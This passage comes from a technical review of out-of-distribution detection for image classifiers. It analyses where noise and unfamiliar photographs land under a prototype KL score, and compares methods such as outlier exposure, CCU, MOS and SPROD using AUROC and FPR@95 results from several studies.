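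The lower limit can't hold for every pair of possible images, because ResNet-18 turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, and no continuous map into fewer dimensions can keep all inputs distinct. The constraint can at best preserve the distances that matter.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of familiarity. If we treat photographs as unrelated images with an average brightness of 0.5 and a contrast of 0.25, two of them are typically 19.6 apart. A photograph and a uniform noise image are typically 21.2 apart, only 8% more, and a photograph and a flat grey image are 13.9 apart. A network that preserved these distances perfectly would place noise slightly outside the photographs and grey images among them.

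Zhang, Das and Kumar therefore replaced the constraint with a layer that compares features with a set of learned prototypes. They report better results than other single-pass methods, but they don't prove that the layer prevents collapse. Their proposition proves only an upper limit on the distance between features, and a network that gives every image the same features would also satisfy it. As printed, the loss term meant to keep the prototypes apart rewards similar prototypes, presumably because of a sign error.

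Contrastive learning instead changes what the network has to remember. One version trains it to recognise two altered copies of the same image and tell them apart from all other images. A supervised version brings images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Keshtmand and colleagues compared both with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, using the Mahalanobis distance as the score and averaging over eight runs:

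| Training | SVHN, AUROC / FPR@95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC / FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.891 / 28.3% | 0.875 / 41.8% |
| Contrastive, no labels | 0.908 / 40.8% | 0.784 / 65.7% |
| Contrastive, with labels | 0.950 / 18.7% | 0.902 / 38.6% |

Keeping more detail about each image was not enough. Contrastive training without labels made the network worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. On SVHN, it improved AUROC, but the network accepted more of the house-number images at the usual threshold. Contrastive training with labels improved all four results.

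### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each feature channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch. For testing, programs normally switch to averages stored during training, but it is easy to leave the network in training mode by mistake.

The filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels shows why this matters. With the standard deviations above, the rescaled outputs would be:

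| Statistics used | Photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stored from photographs | 1 | 5.2 |
| Current batch, each group in its own batches | 1 | 1 |
| Current batch, half photographs and half noise | 0.27 | 1.4 |

When the network normalizes with stored statistics, noise remains unusually strong. If it instead normalizes a batch of only noise using that batch's statistics, the noise enters the next layer at the strength of a photograph. In a mixed batch, noise is still five times stronger than the photographs, but the photographs lose most of their usual signal.

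The choice also affects whether the scaling theorem applies. The theorem still applies with stored statistics, because batch normalisation is then a fixed linear operation. With current-batch statistics, multiplying a whole batch by α changes almost nothing after the first normalisation.

Kang and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation, and found similar trends in how unfamiliar signals weakened. They did not compare stored with current-batch statistics, so their result doesn't show that the choice between them is harmless. The problem is easy to fix by switching the network to evaluation mode before testing, so that it uses the stored statistics.

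### Fading towards a constant

Network outputs tend to drift towards a constant as images become less familiar. This is compatible with the theorem about rising confidence, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues studied altered images of roughly normal size. At that size, the outputs depend on how well an image's features line up with the weights.

Training tends to make each layer respond mainly to the few directions that familiar images use. Kang and colleagues found that the share of an image's features lying in those directions fell as they rotated the image or added noise. The next layer mostly discards whatever lies outside those directions, which explains why these altered images produce weaker signals in later layers. Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified networks without biases.

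On noise images, the drift toward the best constant prediction can be far from complete. Hein and colleagues measured a confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise, whereas a ten-class network that had drifted all the way would have a confidence of about 10%.

The results of Shim's network without the KL term are consistent with a partial drift. Shim reports that the network, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.235 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.02 on noise. If the network gave higher scores to stronger signals, the signals from CIFAR-100 photographs kept more of their strength than those from noise. But Shim didn't measure the signals directly.

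Noise can also strengthen the signal, as it did in one age-prediction network. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A classifier that relies on fine texture might likewise respond more strongly to noise images than one that relies on outlines.

A designer can also choose a loss for which the best constant prediction is cautious, rather than trying to prevent the drift. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignored the image would predict −3.5 for each of ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so it would abstain. The trained networks did abstain more often as images became less familiar, whereas standard classifiers given the same choice almost never abstained.

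ZClassifier's best constant output scores 0.45 against the nearest prototype. Giving the prototypes a length of 10 would raise this to 45, and would raise the score of an image halfway between two classes from 0.25 to 25. Images would keep the same order on the mean part of the score, and small errors in the variances would only matter less relative to it.

### Where does noise land under the prototype KL score?

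These mechanisms lead to three main outcomes for ZClassifier:

| Landing place | Likely cause | Means | Log-variances | Score against nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a prototype | Feature collapse | One near 1, the rest near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0: missed |
| Near zero means | Fading signal | All near 0, or near 0.1 | Near 0 | About 0.5: depends on the threshold |
| Far from all prototypes | Strong or unusual features | Some large, or all shifted | Some may be far from 0 | High: caught |

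A score of 0.5 is suspicious only if familiar images usually score less, as they would if the network met its training target. But the logit-noise test suggested that in Shim's ResNet version, the mean for the correct class exceeded the others by about 3. With that margin, the score against the nearest prototype is at least 1.8, whatever the average of the ten means. Noise images with means near zero would then score lower than the photographs, which would reverse the ranking.

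Shim's ResNet version instead detected noise almost perfectly. If the estimated margin is about right, the network must have mapped the noise far from the prototypes, with large means, unusual variances or both. The reported scores don't show which, and a small change in training could have changed where the network mapped the noise.

The backbone (the layers that produce the features) can decide the outcome because ZClassifier's outputs are a linear function of its features:

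means and log-variances = weights × features + biases

If a noise image produces a short feature vector, the logits are mainly the final layer's biases, which training should set near the best constant prediction. If the features resemble a truck's, the output will be close to the truck prototype. If they are long or point in an unusual direction, the output can be almost anything. Pooling, normalisation and depth all affect which kind of features noise produces, so it isn't surprising that Shim's VGG version failed to detect noise that the ResNet version detected.

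The training loss can matter just as much. Fostiropoulos and Itti trained the same ResNet-18 on SVHN with different losses, then tested it on clipped Gaussian noise and on LSUN scenes. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR@95:

| Training | Gaussian noise | LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.578 / 92.5% | 0.864 / 68.5% |
| Softmax plus a contrastive loss | 0.410 / 97.3% | 0.871 / 53.2% |
| Softmax over distances to learned prototypes | 0.963 / 23.0% | 0.806 / 94.0% |
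| Contrastive loss against learned prototypes | 0.955 / 4.8% | 0.968 / 9.2% |

The softmax over prototype distances fixed most of the noise problem but accepted 94% of the scenes. The proposed method, in the last row, did well on both noise and scenes. In a 64-dimensional space, it pulls each image towards the nearest prototype of its class and pushes it away from those of all other classes. The ordinary network may have been unusually weak, since Meinke and Hein report an AUROC of 0.968 on uniform noise for a plain ResNet-18 trained on SVHN.

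A few measurements would locate the noise in a trained ZClassifier:

- **Feature length and distance to the nearest training features.** Short features indicate fading, and a very small distance indicates collapse.
- **The ten means and ten log-variances, recorded separately.** If the features are unusual but the outputs match a prototype, only the last layer has lost the information, and a score on the features could still catch the noise.
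- **Scores under stored and current-batch statistics.** A large difference means that batch normalisation affects the result.
- **Scores at many contrasts, starting from flat grey.** These would show whether noise crosses the threshold as it gets stronger.

### Training on noise and other outliers

The most direct repair is to include noise in training and penalise confident predictions on it. Hein and colleagues did this in two ways. The simpler method, CEDA, filled half of each batch with smoothed noise. The second, ACET, first changed each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, moving every pixel value by up to 0.3, and then penalised the confidence on the altered image. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

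| OOD images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Training on noise solved the problem for that kind of noise and helped greatly on SVHN, perhaps because images of house numbers are also smooth and have few details. It didn't help on CIFAR-100 or LSUN photographs. But for a network trained on SVHN, ACET reduced the FPR@95 on LSUN from 32.4% to 1.2%. The benefit for other OOD images therefore depends on how much they resemble the training images.

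Neither method increased the CIFAR-10 test error of 8.9%. ACET's main drawback is the computation it needs, since it takes 40 optimisation steps to alter each batch of noise.

CEDA's failure on altered noise shows that a perfect result on random noise guarantees little about other noise. Random samples cover far too few of the possible noise images, and an optimiser can find images between the samples that the network classifies confidently. ACET didn't remove the underlying problem either. On CIFAR-100, inputs had to be scaled by a median factor of 9.9 before its networks reached 99.9% confidence, the same factor as for plain networks.

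Real photographs are more useful outliers than noise when the OOD inputs are also photographs. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a large, varied image collection. Meinke and Hein compared it with several other methods, using Tiny Images as the outliers. Their own method, CCU, adds the two density models to this kind of training. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10:

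| Method | Uniform noise | Worst case near noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MSP | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.958 | 0.873 | 5.6% |
| ODIN (temperature and pixel changes) | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.967 | 0.875 | 5.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.828 | 5.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.966 | 0.000 | 0.903 | 0.882 | 6.7% |
| ACET, starting from Tiny Images | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.869 | 6.1% |
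| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 4.7% |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 5.8% |

The worst-case test started from 200 uniform noise images and searched the area around each one for the image that the detector scored as most familiar. The search covered only regions where CCU guarantees a confidence of at most 11%, so CCU was certain to pass. Most of the other methods failed completely, even those that had detected ordinary uniform noise almost perfectly.

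Outlier exposure was best on photographs, and the density models gave no further improvement. The result on CIFAR-100 overstates how well outlier exposure generalizes to unseen kinds of images, because CIFAR-100 comes from the same Tiny Images collection as the outliers. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.786 to 0.816. CCU's guarantee also came with a larger increase in test error for these networks, from 23.3% for the plain network to 25.9%.

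Ensembles detect unfamiliar images by how much their networks disagree, but the networks may not disagree if averaging or fading affects them all in the same way. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUROC on uniform noise was 0.366, compared with 0.933 for the plain network.

Training ZClassifier to give outliers equal class probabilities, as outlier exposure does, may not make them detectable. Equal probabilities mean equal logits, and ten equal means with unit variances can score as little as 0.45 against the nearest prototype, which may be below the threshold. A safer target for outliers would be one that already scores high, such as zero means and variances of 4, which scores 8.57. Training would then push the variances to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

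The only noise Shim tested on ZClassifier was random. A worst-case test would start from noise and change the pixels to minimise the KL score, instead of maximising confidence. If these changes could bring the image close to a class prototype while it still looked like noise, the near-perfect AUROC would hold only for random noise.

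## Where else do confidence-based detectors break down?

Confidence-based detectors also fail on ordinary photographs. An unfamiliar object can resemble a known class or appear against a familiar background. A classifier with very many classes, or with wrong labels in its training set, is often unsure even about in-distribution (ID) images.

### New classes that share features with known ones

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The network reached 95% accuracy on its own classes, but detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.537, close to guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks using only features that dogs share.

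A prototype KL score would also fail under this form of feature collapse, because a dog image with the same features as a cat image gets the same score. The KL term might even increase the overlap, since pulling the features of all cat images towards a single point can remove details that would have distinguished a dog.

A classifier can be confident about inputs from a new class even when that class doesn't look like a known one to people. When Li and colleagues trained a small network only on automobiles and trucks, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

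To see how much of the problem comes from the features, they trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of an OOD dataset, using examples of both, which no deployed detector has. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

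Much of the other error came from directions in feature space that don't help detect OOD inputs. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But finding those directions required OOD images, and the best ones for ImageNet-OOD made textures and plants harder to detect. ZClassifier has the same difficulty, because its score weights every logit equally.

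### A thousand classes

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a ResNet on each, with 700 images per class. The FPR@95 of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. With more classes, more of them look alike, so the network splits its probability among the similar ones and its confidence on ID images falls towards its confidence on OOD images.

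Unnoticed ImageNet objects in the test photographs may explain some of the rise, because a network trained on 1,000 classes is more likely to recognise one than a network trained on 50. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found few such objects in the iNaturalist plant photographs, and in Huang and Li's tests, MSP still accepted 64% of the plant photographs with 1,000 classes.

The prototype KL score has a similar weakness. With unit variances, an ID image whose means are split evenly among *n* classes scores

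½ × (1 − 1/n)

The score rises from 0.25 for two plausible classes to 0.45 for ten, close to the 0.50 of an image with no evidence for any class. A dog that could belong to any of ten similar breeds would therefore score as almost as unfamiliar as an image that activates no class.

KL Matching was designed for many classes, and it did help here. The table gives averages over plants, textures and two sets of scenes, with all methods starting from the same pretrained network:

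| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.793 | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 81.7% |
| Energy | 0.827 | 71.0% |
| KL Matching | 0.838 | 54.3% |
| MOS | 0.901 | 40.0% |

Huang and Li's method, MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts. Each group has its own softmax and an extra class called "others". In training, a husky image has the label "husky" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, so the method needs no images from outside the 1,000 classes. The score is the smallest of the eight "others" probabilities. If the network can't tell a husky from a malamute, it splits probability between those two classes, and the animal group's "others" probability stays low. An OOD image should get a high "others" probability in every group.

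KL Matching was still better than MOS on textures, with an FPR@95 of 49.7% against 60.4%. None of the four OOD sets contained animals from outside the training classes. Such animals would be a harder test for MOS because they resemble a group that the network has learned well.

### Familiar backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They controlled how often each kind of bird appeared on its usual background. As OOD images they used land and water scenes, plus three unrelated datasets, one of which was SVHN. These are the shares that the energy score accepted, averaged over four runs:

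| Training birds on their usual background | Land and water scenes | Unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

When the correlation was strongest, the detector accepted about three quarters of the land and water scenes. The network classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, so it had evidently learned to rely on the background.

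The correlation explains only part of the failure. At 50% correlation, the background gives no information about the bird, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the scenes. Results for the scenes also varied by 12 to 13 points between runs, nearly as much as the rise from 60% to 74%. The rise was larger for the unrelated datasets, which shows that relying on backgrounds can also weaken detection of images that share nothing with the training set.

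A calculation suggests that a prototype KL score would behave similarly. Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common, 90% of each are on their usual background, and the network uses only the background. Its best output for any image with water is then 0.9 for "waterbird" and 0.1 for "landbird", which scores 0.01. A landbird photographed on water is ID, but in a network that uses both cues, its output could be halfway between the prototypes, which scores 0.25. An empty lake would then appear more in-distribution than a real bird. If bird type and background were uncorrelated, the lake would also score 0.25, the highest value possible for a mixture of two prototypes.

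Distances between features can do much better if the features come from elsewhere. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a pretrained ResNet-50 and tested detectors on five datasets in which the OOD images share misleading cues with the ID images. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Waterbirds | Average of five datasets |
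|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.623 | 0.619 |
| KL Matching | 0.512 | 0.607 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 | 0.722 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.986 | 0.803 |
| SPROD, several prototypes per class | 0.988 | 0.850 |

SPROD starts with one prototype per class, the average of the normalised features of that class's training images. This average is biased towards the class's most common background. SPROD therefore classifies the training images by their nearest prototype and gives the misclassified ones, such as landbirds on water, their own prototypes. It then reassigns each image to the nearest prototype within its class and recomputes the averages. The OOD score is an input's distance to the nearest prototype.

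An experiment by Zohrabi and colleagues supports the way ZClassifier scores images. Detection became much worse when they put the same prototype distances through a softmax, especially with only two classes. But they found that fine-tuning the network on the bird images generally hurt detection, most of all for scores based on features. ZClassifier trains its whole network on the ID images, so it may lose the information that made these distances work. SPROD itself did poorly (0.616) on one dataset, where the classes were hair colours and the OOD images showed bald men.

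### Wrong labels

Most detection studies use carefully labelled training sets. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they used labels from three people per image. The majority label was wrong for 9% of images, and the worst of the three was wrong for 40%.

Even the 9% error rate reduced the median AUROC by more than five points. The next table gives each detector's best AUROC across the networks they trained, with human labels in the last two columns:

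| Score | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 |
| SHE, similarity to the class average | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.832 |
| MSP | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| KL Matching | 0.908 | 0.837 | 0.748 |

The main problem was ID images that the network misclassified. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared only those images with OOD images, MSP had a median AUROC of about 0.5, however accurate the classifier was. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6 on this comparison. The weakness is easy to miss when a classifier makes few mistakes, and it becomes visible when wrong training labels cause more of them.

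In theory, wrong labels would do limited damage to the prototype KL score. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the best output for a truck has a mean of 0.6 for "truck" and about 0.04 for each of the others. Its score is 0.09, still far below the 0.45 of the best constant output. If all the mislabelled trucks are labelled "automobile", the score is 0.16.

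Real networks, however, tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, which can send similar test images to the wrong prototype or between two prototypes. Images that land in between can score as high as OOD ones. In the published results, detectors that measure distances between features did better than those that compute scores from a classifier's outputs. The results don't include ZClassifier, but it also scores outputs. KL Matching, which like ZClassifier compares outputs with one reference per class, had the largest drop in the table.

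Training methods that tolerate wrong labels don't necessarily restore OOD detection. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested seven such methods with the energy score. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomised, two methods had similar accuracies (74.6% and 77.0%) but AUROCs of 0.478 and 0.774 on near-OOD images. Each result comes from a single run. For another method, switching from correct to wrong labels lowered the AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images from about 0.71 to about 0.50, even though the number of mistakes fell.

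Mao and colleagues partly fixed this by adding artificial outliers near the class boundaries during training. This helped more consistently with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) instead adjusts the training loss to account for wrong labels, and reports better detection than existing methods.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula won't fix any of these failures, because they all occur for the same reason: the scores don't measure whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax and logit scores measure uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, and feature distances measure how unusual the network's representation of the image is.

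A blurred ID photograph that could be a truck or an automobile might have means of 0.5 for each class, giving it a ZClassifier score of 0.25. A tractor, which isn't in CIFAR-10 but resembles a truck, might have means of 0.95 for "truck" and 0.05 for "automobile", giving it a score of 0.0025. Any threshold low enough to flag the tractor would also flag the blurred photograph. The score correctly ranks the photograph as more ambiguous between the two classes, but this ranking doesn't show which image is out-of-distribution.

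Both kinds of error occur in practice. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network is unsure about them although they are plainly ID. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had AUROCs of only about 0.6. Networks were about as confident on images of stripes, which are OOD, as on ID images, and the same scores did little better than chance.

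Estimating uncertainty about the network's weights doesn't solve the problem, because that uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates and would disappear with unlimited ID data, even though OOD images would still exist. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian last layer on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its OOD detection got worse with more training data, approaching an ordinary network's performance.

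Even a perfect model of the ID data can be a poor detector. In a one-dimensional example, ID values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Distance from the true ID centre gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the reference centre far to the left makes it a terrible model of the ID data, but the AUROC improves to 0.921 because the score now rises with the value. If the OOD values were centred on −2, the same move would give an AUROC of 0.079. The best reference therefore depends on where the OOD inputs are, which nobody knows in advance. The mean part of a prototype KL score is a squared distance of this kind, so the same argument applies to it.

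An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, Li and colleagues found that MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, which is poor but much better than the 95% expected from random scores.

Confidence-based detection also improves with better networks. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the images as in-distribution when run on a ResNet-18 and 56% when run on the largest vision transformer. Among 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had higher AUROCs, although some of the best had seen the OOD classes during pretraining. Outlier exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten points.

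Some of the "errors" may also be useful. If an image lies halfway between two classes, the prediction is wrong about half the time, so it makes sense to pass the image to a person even though it is ID. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also question whether a safe system should ignore ID mistakes. This defence doesn't apply to the tractor, which the detector accepts with a wrong label. The objection is a good reason not to expect guarantees from these scores, but it does little to justify abandoning them where tests on realistic OOD images show a benefit.

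### Which scores win on which networks?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and a vision transformer (ViT). They trained both on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. Their main measures track how many failures get through as a detector accepts more images. They then used statistical tests to find which scores tied for best. The most frequent winners were:

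| Task | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised entropy |
| Near-OOD images | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Stronger shifts | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

Softmax scores did best on both networks at finding ordinary mistakes, the task that matches what they measure. For stronger shifts on VGG-13, the best methods used the geometry of the features. NNGuide adjusts the energy score by an image's similarity to its nearest training images, fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes, and CTM takes the cosine between an image's features and the closest class's weight vector, which acts as a prototype.

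On the ViT, GradNorm and kernel PCA were more reliable. GradNorm measures how strongly the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output responds to changes in the last layer's weights. Kernel PCA measures how poorly patterns learned from in-distribution features reconstruct a new image's features.

The comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because the VGG networks were trained from scratch and the ViT was pretrained. It also excluded misclassified ID images from the OOD tests. This keeps misclassification detection separate from OOD detection, but it removes many of the ambiguous images that make detection hard in practice.

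Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the results by neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, the averages are equally far apart, and each average aligns with its class's weights in the last layer. VGG-13 came close to this pattern on Tiny ImageNet, where CTM did especially well. If the features of ID images lie almost exactly on their class prototypes, an image whose features lie elsewhere is easier to detect. The fine-tuned ViT was further from collapse, and prototype scores were less useful on it.

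One-hot prototypes have the same arrangement that neural collapse produces. After subtracting their average, every pair of the ten CIFAR-10 prototypes has a cosine of −1/9, the most even spread possible. By this analysis, a prototype score should suit a ZClassifier that reached its training target, except on OOD images such as the dogs, which landed on a known class rather than between classes.

But neural collapse concerns the features, whereas ZClassifier's loss constrains only the outputs. With ten classes, the last layer of the ResNet-18 version turns 512 features into 20 numbers, so an image's features can vary along at least 492 independent directions without changing its score. An OOD image that is unusual only in those directions would pass the prototype KL test, though a score computed from the features could still flag it.
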